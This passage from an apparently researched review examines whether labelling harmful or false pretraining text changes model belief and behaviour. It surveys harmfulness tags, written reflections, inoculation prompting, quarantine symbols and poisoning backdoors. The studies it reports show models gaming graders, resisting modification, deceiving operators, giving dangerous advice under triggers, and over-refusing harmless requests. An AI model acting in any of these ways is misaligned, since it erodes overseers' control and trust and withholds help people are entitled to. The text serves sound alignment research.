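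The same reasoning may explain how models handle famous fiction. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B gave entities such as Hogwarts an average probability of only 0.002 of being real, although most copies of a novel carry no label that a model could rely on. The web also contains reviews, interviews with authors and film listings, all of which treat Hogwarts as made up. Pretraining on such a mixture can evidently teach a model to separate much fiction from fact without labels. This is a reason to expect labels to work better in pretraining than in a narrow fine-tuning run. It also suggests that labels would add least where other text on the subject is plentiful. They are most needed for obscure falsehoods that nobody has corrected. The closest test of that case is Penman's novelists, about whom the model knew nothing else, and there the warnings scored 0.01.

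Pretraining differs from these experiments in other ways, not all of which favour labels. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, belief usually appeared after between 1 and 5 million tokens about a single claim. Few falsehoods reach that concentration in an ordinary training mix without some contradiction. On the other hand, the effect was weak when Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. Allen-Zhu and Li found a strong effect when training from scratch, but for usefulness rather than truth. None of these studies pretrained a model on natural text marked as true or false.

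On present evidence, a label's track record probably matters more than when it appears in training. Even a label with a good record may only reduce a model's belief in the labelled text, since the gap in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment was small.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could settle much of this by varying the mark's track record and the stage of training independently. They would invent a few thousand claims and divide them into teaching claims and test claims. The model would train on documents marked as false about both groups, and on unmarked text that gives the correct information only for the teaching claims. A second model would train on the same marked documents, but with unrelated text in place of the corrections, so that the mark had a clear meaning in English but no track record.

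Each model would have two versions, one with the documents spread through pretraining and one with them in a fine-tuning run at the end. Both versions would use the same number of documents for each claim. The models should have at least a billion parameters, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little effect below that size.

The researcher would then ask about the test claims without any mark. Let b₀ be the rate of belief in a model that never saw the claims, b_U the rate after training on unmarked documents at the same stage, and b_M the rate after training on marked ones. The protection that the mark gives is

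(b_U − b_M) / (b_U − b₀)

which is 1 if the mark prevents all of the added belief and 0 if it prevents none. If the track record is what counts, protection should be high with the corrections and low without them at both stages. If pretraining is what counts, the mark should protect in pretraining even without the corrections, and do little in fine-tuning even with them.

To find out whether labelling had any advantage over deletion, the researcher would also ask each model what the marked documents had claimed. A model that can report a claim it disbelieves has learned from the text without adopting it. If the model cannot report the claim, deleting the documents would have had the same result.

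## What harmfulness tags and written commentary have done in pretraining

A label might change what a model does even if it has little effect on what the model believes. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by marking harmful text throughout pretraining and then checking whether the finished model helps people do harm. Some used a single repeated tag, and others wrote a few sentences of commentary into the text. Both kinds of model behaved better than ordinary ones, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the researchers also changed other parts of the training.

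### How Safety Pretraining scores and tags text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in Korbak and colleagues' experiment with good and bad tokens. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first scored a sample of web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A page scored 0 if it contained nothing objectionable, 1 for mild swearing, 3 for stereotypes or moderate violence, 4 for slurs or extremist beliefs, and 5 for violent threats or instructions for crimes.

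Scoring the full collection of 600 billion tokens required a less expensive method, so the researchers used two classifiers: a language model with 7 billion parameters that applied the same written rules, and a smaller model trained on the scored sample. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which flags more pages that are harmless but misses fewer that are harmful.

The researchers then inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" into the harmful text. The tags go in at random positions and amount to 5 per cent of the text's length, so a page of 1,000 tokens gets about 50 of them. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. Safe text never contains it, because a tag that also turned up in recipes would be a poor sign of harm. An ideal model would therefore give the tag a probability of

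p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(harmful | text so far)

Software can read the model's probability for the tag at any point in a text, which makes the tag a version of Dearnaley's warning light. The tag's probability is 5 per cent when the model assigns a 100 per cent probability to being in the middle of harmful text, and 1 per cent when it assigns 20 per cent.

People's prompts contain no tags, which weakens the model's warning of harmful text. In harmful training text, a run of 50 tokens has a probability of only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of containing no tag. Suppose a prompt of that length is worded so that harmful and safe sources are equally likely. The missing tags then lower the ideal model's estimate that the source is harmful from 50 to 7 per cent, and the probability of the tag from 2.5 to about 0.4 per cent. The missing tags may also improve the answer, because a model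 that treats the text as safe should continue it safely, much as if it had been given a good token. Maini and colleagues also put some tagged answers into post-training, which may keep the warning from weakening so much.

### Safe Beam Search

Beam search is a way of generating text that keeps several partial answers going at once and repeatedly retains the most probable. Safe Beam Search, which Maini and colleagues designed to make use of the tag, adds a check at every step:

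1. Extend each partial answer with several of its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of the resulting candidates, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest, and repeat.

As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "The office was locked, so he" and the search keeps two partial answers.

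| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| picked | 0.30 | 0.021 | Discarded |
| forced | 0.24 | 0.028 | Discarded |
| called | 0.16 | 0.002 | Kept |
| smashed | 0.12 | 0.034 | Discarded |
| waited | 0.10 | 0.001 | Kept |
| knocked | 0.05 | 0.001 | Safe, but less probable |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "picked" and "forced". Safe Beam Search continues with "called" and "waited", even though the model assigned a higher probability to a break-in.

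The search compares candidates only with one another and always discards half of them. It therefore discards good sentences in a harmless conversation, and if every candidate is harmful, it keeps the less harmful half. It also looks only one token ahead, so a harmful plan that begins innocently can survive for some time unless the model already predicts where it is going.

### How much the tag contributed

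The researchers combined tagging with other changes to the training data. For text that scored 1 to 3, another language model wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained why the subject was sensitive. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and the researchers turned those conversations into short moral lessons.

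Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before post-training, the rate was 44 per cent for the ordinary model and 11 per cent for the safety-pretrained one. Post-training that included refusals brought every model's rate close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and the differences between the models reappeared. The table gives the rates after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above, and the last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability.

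| Pretraining | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | Not tested separately |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% | Not reported |

Filtering made the model slightly worse, which supports the view that a model needs some experience of bad text to handle it well. Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons together lowered the rate from 43.8 to 20.0 per cent without any tags. In Maini and colleagues' figures, the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the lessons by 5.1, although the paper describes the lessons as the largest gain.

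In the last row, it falls by another 11.6 points. The tag accounts for at most that much, because the same step also introduced Safe Beam Search and the tagged answers in post-training. A model that had learned the tag but generated text in the ordinary way might have improved much less.

When Maini and colleagues used the tag only in post-training, after ordinary pretraining, about 30 per cent of attacks succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning. The rate was about 8 per cent for the full recipe, which uses tags in pretraining. This is some evidence that the tag has to be there from pretraining, but the full recipe also includes rewritten text, refusals and lessons, which probably account for much of the gap. The researchers also varied the number of tags, and tags making up 5 per cent of the text's length worked better than 3 or 10 per cent.

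### Starting the interventions earlier or later

Some of the same researchers tested the recipe again in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, this time starting the interventions at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. Until the interventions began, each model trained only on safe text. The researchers ran the series once with the full recipe and once without the tags.

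The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model generated its answers. With Safe Beam Search, models were safest when the interventions began at the start of pretraining. This held before post-training, after post-training, and after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining usually gave the safest model. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe before post-training, as in the earlier study.

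A plausible reason for the difference is that Safe Beam Search depends directly on the tag's probability, and a model that sees the tag for longer learns to predict it more accurately. Consistent with this, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states could separate harmful from safe text more easily when the interventions began earlier, and the effect was stronger in the models trained with tags. Since the tags were the planned difference between the two series, this is the clearest sign that they had an effect of their own. They made the model better at distinguishing harmful text from safe text, though a model can make that distinction and still comply with a harmful request.

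The exception came when the researchers attacked the models with strings of characters that a program had optimised to make them comply. Under Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent resisted these attacks much better than the model that started at the beginning. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

Neither study trained a model with tags alone, so neither shows whether tags would have helped on their own. In the timing study, models that started later were also trained on fewer refusals and less rewritten text, so the effect of timing is mixed with the effect of quantity. However, quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on the most of this material were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

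Starting early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2 per cent for the earliest start, 36.7 for a start at 20 per cent, 35.6 for a start at 60 per cent and 36.1 for the model trained only on safe text. With Safe Beam Search, models that started early refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

### Commentary in the assistant's own voice

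A tag can mark a passage as harmful but cannot explain why. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) replaced the tag with a short written reflection. They also mention a concurrent project that inserts safety judgements between segments of text.

They started with 500 billion tokens of text and scored every document with Maini and colleagues' classifier. Documents that scored 3 or more counted as harmful and made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens. They added a random sample of harmless documents of equal total length, so that the reflections would not appear only beside harmful text. Together, the two sets contained 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the collection.

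For each of these documents, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens. It worked from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power, and cited those that applied. For a harmless document, one short sentence was enough. The reflections made up only about 0.55 per cent of the training text, but writing them took roughly 13,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as much as training one of the larger models.

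The instructions for the reflections cover fiction, asking the writer to distinguish a text that portrays wrongdoing from one that glorifies it. The constitution applies the same test to novels about sexual violence, which may depict an assault to show its consequences but may not make it exciting. This test goes further than a fiction label, which would treat both kinds of novel alike. For the invented passage about a system that copies itself to a second server, the writer might note that the system deceives its operator and that the passage describes this without approval. But the writer is given only the text before the reflection, so it cannot take into account a later chapter that presents the system as a hero.

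A special token introduces each reflection, and post-training later uses the same token to introduce the assistant's answers. This resembles Alex Cloud's idea of a new symbol for the assistant that appears only in text the developer controls. The model therefore has two things to learn from an annotated document. Write a for the part before the reflection, b for the part after it, and r for the reflection itself. Training maximises

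log p(a) + log p(r | a, assistant token) + log p(b | a)

The reflection r is missing from the last term because Minder and colleagues prevented the model from using it to predict the rest of the document. The model therefore learns the harmful document just as it would have without commentary, whereas a conventional label changes the conditions under which a model learns a text. It separately learns how the assistant responds to the document, so it can still predict what a villain would say while speaking in a different voice as the assistant.

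### What the reflections changed

The main experiment compared five models, each with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text, and a second was never trained to predict the harmful documents, which is a form of filtering. The other three were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, in a final stage, or in both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations, using the assistant's new voice.

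Minder and colleagues tested the models on 678 questions about everyday decisions, each with four options, one of which fits the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining chose that option 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Some improvement was to be expected, because the questions test the values that the reflections taught.

Dilemmas in which an AI must choose what to do are a harder test, because the reflections were not written with them in mind. In one, the AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The researchers found many of the published labels for risky choices doubtful, so they kept only the dilemmas whose labels they had confirmed. The table shows by how many percentage points the model with reflections throughout pretraining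 outscored the ordinary model, at two sizes.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions | 11 | 11.5 |
| Hardest constitution questions | about 6 | about 18 |
| Risky choices in AI dilemmas | 2.2 | 18.2 |

Adding reflections only in the final stage was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, but it did not improve choices in the AI dilemmas. Filtering did not improve those choices either. The researchers trained each kind of model once at each size, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of these gaps. However, an 18-point gain is large, and the model trained on the reflections in both stages showed a similar shift.

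Most of the improvement appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model with reflections made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the ordinary one, and the two were too close to tell apart on the constitution questions. Post-training on the rewritten answers then widened the gap on risky choices to 18.2 points. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts instead, most of the advantage in the AI dilemmas did not appear. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character in the reflections. The special token contributed little to this, and the style and content of the answers mattered much more. For Cloud's proposal, this suggests that a new symbol is less useful than consistent writing about the assistant.

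In one test of the connection, the researchers removed all post-training examples that cited a particular article of the constitution. The ordinary model then never cited that article. The model with reflections still cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate, averaged over five such articles, so some of what it learned in pretraining had carried over.

Smaller experiments, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, help to show what the reflections were doing:

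- Plain summaries in place of reflections left the score on the constitution questions close to the ordinary model's, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.
- Reflections in the third person did little better than summaries on those questions. They contained the same judgements and citations, but in nobody's voice in particular.
- Reflections on only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, worked less well than reflections on both.
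- When the model learned to write the reflections but not to predict the harmful documents themselves, most of the gain on the constitution questions disappeared.

The third-person result is discouraging for labelling in the usual sense, because a third-person comment is essentially a detailed label that describes from outside what is wrong with a text. The first-person version worked better, presumably because it gave the model examples of the assistant's own judgement, which post-training could build on. The result about harmful documents is more encouraging for people who want to keep bad text, because it suggests that learning to predict the text made the commentary more useful. But all these differences are small. On questions where guessing would score 25 per cent, the ordinary model of this size scored 26 and the best one 37.

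Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' released model, which was trained on ten times as much text as the models in these smaller experiments. It resisted jailbreaks better than any of them, but it refused 33 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for the others. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained version, it refused only 17 per cent, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from refusing too much. Maini and colleagues had not found excessive refusals in their own tests.

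### From dangerous requests to rogue AI

The tagging studies tested whether a model would help a person do something harmful. Turner is worried about situations in which nobody makes such a request. For example, an AI facing shutdown has to recognise that its own next step would be wrong, and a model can be very good at refusing to explain bomb-making without being any better at recognising this.

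Few stories about rogue AI would have carried the tag anyway. Maini and colleagues' scale covers swearing, sex, violence, crime, bad advice and private information, but has no category for an AI that deceives the people in charge of it. The invented shutdown passage contains no violence or offensive language, so it might well score 0, and a careful research paper on how an AI could escape its developers almost certainly would. Because a missing tag means that text is safe under this scheme, the model could learn the behaviour in these documents as normal and acceptable. A developer could add AI misconduct to the scale, but the existing results don't show how well the tag would work for it.

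In Minder and colleagues' study, commentary on ordinary human wrongdoing improved the model's choices in dilemmas where the wrongdoer would have been an AI. The improvement was clearest in dilemmas about deception, power-seeking, privacy and gaming a measure of success. The study's constitution has no article about how an AI should behave, and nobody chose documents because they were about AI. The result is therefore a reason to hope that developers need not find and label every story about a scheming machine.

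The experiment is weaker evidence that labels neutralise stories about rogue AI, because every model trained on the whole collection saw the same amount of text about rogue AI. The reflections may have worked mainly by adding examples of an assistant with good judgement, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories of aligned AI. Each dilemma offered only two written answers, and the researchers inferred a model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to them. They did not test the models as agents with software tools, or after reinforcement learning.

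The benefit also reversed in one category. In dilemmas about whether an AI should resist people's attempts to modify its behaviour or goals, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. Part of the reason may be that the constitution has principles supporting people's autonomy and opposing coercion, but none saying that an AI should accept correction. A model that applied those principles to itself might object to being changed. Many stories of rogue AI are about this kind of resistance, so commentary meant to counter them would have to address it directly.

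## Whether behaviour learned under a label stays under it

Even if a model trained on labelled bad text behaves well without the label, a prompt that resembles that text could bring the bad behaviour back, according to the mixture formula that critics of labelling rely on. Researchers have mostly tested this prediction by fine-tuning a model to misbehave in one marked context and then looking for the same behaviour elsewhere. They have found it repeatedly, even in models that pass ordinary safety tests.

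### Inoculation prompting

In most of these experiments, the label is an instruction. Anthropic describes inoculation prompting, a method for developers who have to train a model on flawed examples, such as programs that cheat on software tests. The developer includes an instruction to cheat in every training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. The model can then associate the cheating with the instruction, which should make it less likely to cheat by default.

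Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to separate two habits in training answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

Turner's bad token would work much like an inoculation prompt, which is a plain-language request for the behaviour, except that the token has no meaning until training gives it one.

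Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, and has started to use it in training Claude (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues examined whether such remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They tested inoculation prompting and two simpler remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, and training on good examples afterwards. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first on their own and then with a cue from the bad training examples added. They call misaligned behaviour that appears only with such a cue "conditional misalignment".

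In one test of mixing harmful with harmless training data, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary questions. It gave one 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip as in the ordinary question.

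The effect was larger with computer code. Training on code with hidden security flaws is a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, and the researchers mixed such code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 per cent. But when a system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the conversation) told the model to put its answer in a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent. With the same system prompt, the rate was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code.

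Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and the coding prompt raised the rate only to 0.41 per cent.

In one experiment with inoculation prompting, the instruction became a trigger for the learned behaviour. The training data included 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate was close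 to 100 per cent, far higher than for the models trained without inoculation.

The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought out the persona, up to 90 per cent of the time in some models and never in others. In many cases, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it out too, which suggests that the models were reacting more to the prompt's form and wording than to its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona came back only under prompts very close to the original.

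Dubiński and colleagues explain this by dividing what a model learns into two parts. A model can get better at predicting bad examples by becoming worse in general, or by becoming worse only in contexts that resemble those examples. Ordinary conversations counteract the general change, but few of them contain a Python template, so they provide little evidence about how to behave when one appears. The standard questions don't contain one either, so the model passes them. When the template is present, the model misbehaves as broadly as one given no remedy, including on subjects unrelated to code.

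Two changes to the training reduced the misalignment that returned with the inoculation prompt. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6 per cent of the time with the prompt restored if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent when the training answers included the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning has both features, which may partly explain its good results, but Anthropic measured those results without the inoculation prompt, so they do not show how much misbehaviour the prompt would bring back.

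### A quarantine made from a new symbol

When a label is an ordinary phrase, behaviour learned under it can leak into other contexts, partly because the same words appear in other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by using a new symbol, much as Alex Cloud had suggested for the assistant. They first had to teach the model what the symbol meant, because a model cannot attribute bad behaviour to a symbol that means nothing to it. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a label can contain the behaviour learned under it.

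1. They took Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, before any post-training. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of generated documents about a quarantine mode, named by the new symbol, and on an equal amount of its original pretraining text.
2. They taught it to hold a conversation, using 200,000 ordinary examples that did not mention the symbol.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. A system prompt containing the symbol told the model that it was in quarantine mode.
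4. They tested it with a plain system prompt that left the symbol out.

The midtraining documents describe an AI that may misbehave in quarantine mode, so that researchers can study its failures, but behaves well everywhere else. In one of them, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm. The AI blames weightlifting and suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the symptoms may be signs of a heart attack, and that outside quarantine the AI would have told the user to get emergency help.

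The best version of the midtraining covered dangerous advice, misuse by people, and rogue behaviour such as deception and self-preservation. With it, 21 per cent of the model's answers to new questions about money, medicine and sport were misaligned, compared with 49 per cent without the midtraining. On six broader tests, which included questions about the model's goals and an offer to help it escape, the rate was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent. Documents about only misuse or only rogue behaviour also helped, even though the model was later trained on dangerous advice. Developers may therefore not need to predict exactly which bad behaviour will appear later.

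The model still learned from the quarantined examples. Four versions of the dangerous-advice data had answers written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose and verse respectively. These styles carried over to ordinary prompts, while much of the misalignment did not. But the model probably knew all four styles already, so the test does not show that it could learn a new skill from quarantined examples.

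### How much of the effect came from the label's meaning

A model trained under an unusual system prompt may misbehave less when the prompt is removed just because the two situations look different. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained another model with the same system prompts but none of the midtraining documents. That model misbehaved no less than one trained on the dangerous advice without any such prompt, so the wording of the prompt could not explain the improvement. This control also lacked the new symbol, since its tokenizer split the name into ordinary tokens.

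Three more controls had midtraining documents in which the symbol meant something harmless. In one set, quarantine mode made the AI turn every conversation to baking. In another it made the AI bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the third it made no difference to the AI's behaviour. On average, these documents reduced misalignment by 9 percentage points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests, compared with 32 and 20 points for the documents about unsafe behaviour. About two thirds of the average benefit on the broader tests therefore didn't depend on the documents describing misbehaviour. The model may have learned mainly that the symbol marks an unusual situation, and only partly that it marks a dangerous one.

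The symbol's meaning mattered more in reinforcement learning. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for dangerous advice and used no remedy, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The harmless documents failed to contain it. The documents covering all three kinds of unsafe behaviour kept it close to zero outside quarantine in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the researchers also rewarded the models for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better than quarantining, and the quarantined models became more misaligned whenever a question came with formatting instructions like those in training.

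### Where the quarantine failed

O'Brien and colleagues gave the 120-billion-parameter model new system prompts that mentioned a special mode but did not contain the symbol. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The last row shows results for the comparison model, which had no quarantine midtraining.

| System prompt | Advice questions | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% | 17% |
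| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" mode, in ordinary letters | 51% | 37% |
| Plain, no quarantine midtraining | 49% | 41% |

The English word "quarantine" alone cancelled the whole benefit on the advice questions and most of it on the broader tests. Before the model trained on dangerous advice, none of these prompts had any noticeable effect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a similar pattern in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Training tied a behaviour to one cue, but the behaviour spread somewhat to a similar cue and barely to others.

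Using a more unusual symbol as the label would probably not stop the behaviour from appearing without it. The documents have to explain the symbol in ordinary words, as they would a new symbol for the assistant, and those words can then have the same effect as the symbol.

The method also worked less well in other models of the same family. It was unreliable in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not noticeably on the advice questions, and documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned the method for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the failures may reflect poor settings rather than model size.

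More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, misalignment on the advice questions was lowest (26 per cent) with 300 million tokens and rose to 38 per cent with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may eventually have learned more from the descriptions of misbehaviour than from the statements confining it to quarantine. If so, the result resembles the failure of written warnings to stop models from believing false documents.

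Inoculation prompting remains the simpler choice because it needs no midtraining. It also led to less dangerous advice than the quarantine, about the same misalignment on the broader tests, and better transfer of the harmless styles. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method does not replace inoculation prompting.

### Why clean text can sharpen a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding a large amount of good text can strengthen what a model learns from a little bad text. They put an inoculation prompt before each of 970 examples of a model gaming the way its work was graded, such as by satisfying a scoring rule without doing the task well. After Qwen3-8B trained on these alone, 6.7 per cent of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. The researchers then replaced 80 per cent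 of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent under the inoculation prompt and stayed at about 4 per cent under the normal one.

Another experiment shows the effect more clearly. A model with a hidden instruction to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on only these lists never spoke German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other people by a model without the instruction, the second model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

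Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the bad examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. The model tends to choose the task, because it is the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so nothing shows. Clean examples have the task without the German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. With n_b bad examples and n_c clean ones, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out in ordinary conversation is

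L = 1 / (1 + c/n_b + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task (a) and with the trigger (c), and a is much smaller than c. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 bad examples, L is 3 per cent when there are no clean examples. It rises to 63 per cent with 5,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1), and to 76 per cent with 100,000. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 per cent however many there are.

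In the experiment with gamed tasks, the kind of clean data mattered in much the same way. Replacing the similar tasks with arithmetic problems left the rate at 6.0 per cent, and replacing them with general instructions raised it only to 9.7 per cent.

Labelled pretraining text would contain a lot of this contrast. A thriller about a rogue AI might carry the bad token while thousands of other thrillers and articles about AI did not, so the token could become a strong trigger. But the same contrast helps keep the behaviour from appearing on unlabelled prompts, and labels on factual claims seem to need something like it to work at all. A label that confines a behaviour well will probably also be good at triggering it.

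Clean examples have the opposite effect when they carry the label themselves. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, replaced up to half of the bad answers under an inoculation prompt with good ones. The bad behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, and on average it did not become more common elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues had in effect done the same in pretraining, because their bad token was attached to so many harmless sentences.

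### Is a known trigger safer than an unknown one?

Unlabelled bad text can create triggers too. The poisonous fish recipes had no label, but the sea still became a cue for misbehaviour, and a developer who did not know about the recipes would have no reason to test for it. Defenders of labelling can argue that with a token marking text as bad, the developer at least knows about the trigger and can block it.

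Dymkiewicz and colleagues provide the best evidence for this argument. They fine-tuned six models on data in which nearly every example combined a useful habit with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. Clean examples, which made up 5 per cent of the data, showed only the useful habit. The researchers gave these clean examples a variety of prompts, including some that forbade the unwanted habit, whereas ordinary inoculation prompting would give them the same instruction as the rest. They also repeated the clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training. In all six models, the unwanted habit then appeared much less under other prompts than it did after ordinary inoculation, though still more on average than in models trained entirely on clean examples.

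They then added a password to the instruction on the bad examples, and gave some of the clean examples the same instruction with a wrong password or none. The correct password brought out much more of the unwanted behaviour than any wrong or altered password they tried. A company could delete the password from users' messages before they reached the model. In an earlier post on the same work, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that an unused symbol from the model's vocabulary worked about as well as a rare word as the password. But in some cases the password brought out part of the behaviour even without the instruction.

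A filter that deleted the quarantine symbol would not have prevented the leak O'Brien and colleagues found, because none of the prompts in the table contained the symbol. The leak might have been smaller with clean examples like those Dymkiewicz and colleagues used. Every dangerous-advice conversation carried the symbol, but there were no examples of good advice under similar prompts from which the model could learn where the behaviour should stop.

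The developer can also train against a trigger it knows. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes putting the inoculation prompt back and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the written trigger with a small frozen add-on that already produces the bad behaviour. They train the rest of the model on the flawed examples with the add-on attached, then remove it. Unexpected prompts triggered the bad behaviour much less strongly than with inoculation prompting, though their estimates of the overall advantage over other methods are uncertain.

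A known label is therefore safer than no label if the company controls what reaches the model and has trained it to behave well under similar-looking prompts. The label does not remove the natural cues in the text, so the company still has to look for those. Once people can download the model, the company can no longer block the label.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these experiments labelled bad documents in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues came closest, but they used midtraining only to define the symbol, and the model did not learn to give dangerous advice until fine-tuning. Turner's proposal would introduce both the token and the bad behaviour in pretraining, followed by a long period of post-training without the token.

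Some of these differences favour labels. Nearly all the bad examples in fine-tuning show the assistant misbehaving, whereas a thriller shows a character doing so, which may affect the assistant less. Pretraining text also contains much more varied examples of unlabelled good behaviour than a few thousand conversations can. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, later training on helpful conversations left only a small conditional effect, and commercial post-training is far longer.

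Other differences make pretraining harder. Fine-tuning researchers know which examples are bad, while a pretraining developer has to find them among billions of documents. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, leaving some bad examples unlabelled raised leakage substantially, but labelling good examples by mistake did little harm. The labelling errors in those experiments were random, whereas a real classifier might keep missing the same kind of story. A small number of documents may also be enough to create a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the models were trained on.

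Inoculation can at least be combined with alignment pretraining, which uses text chosen to encourage good behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had such pretraining. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less in all three. Some of the protection remained when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, so the method may do more than tie bad behaviour to a trigger.

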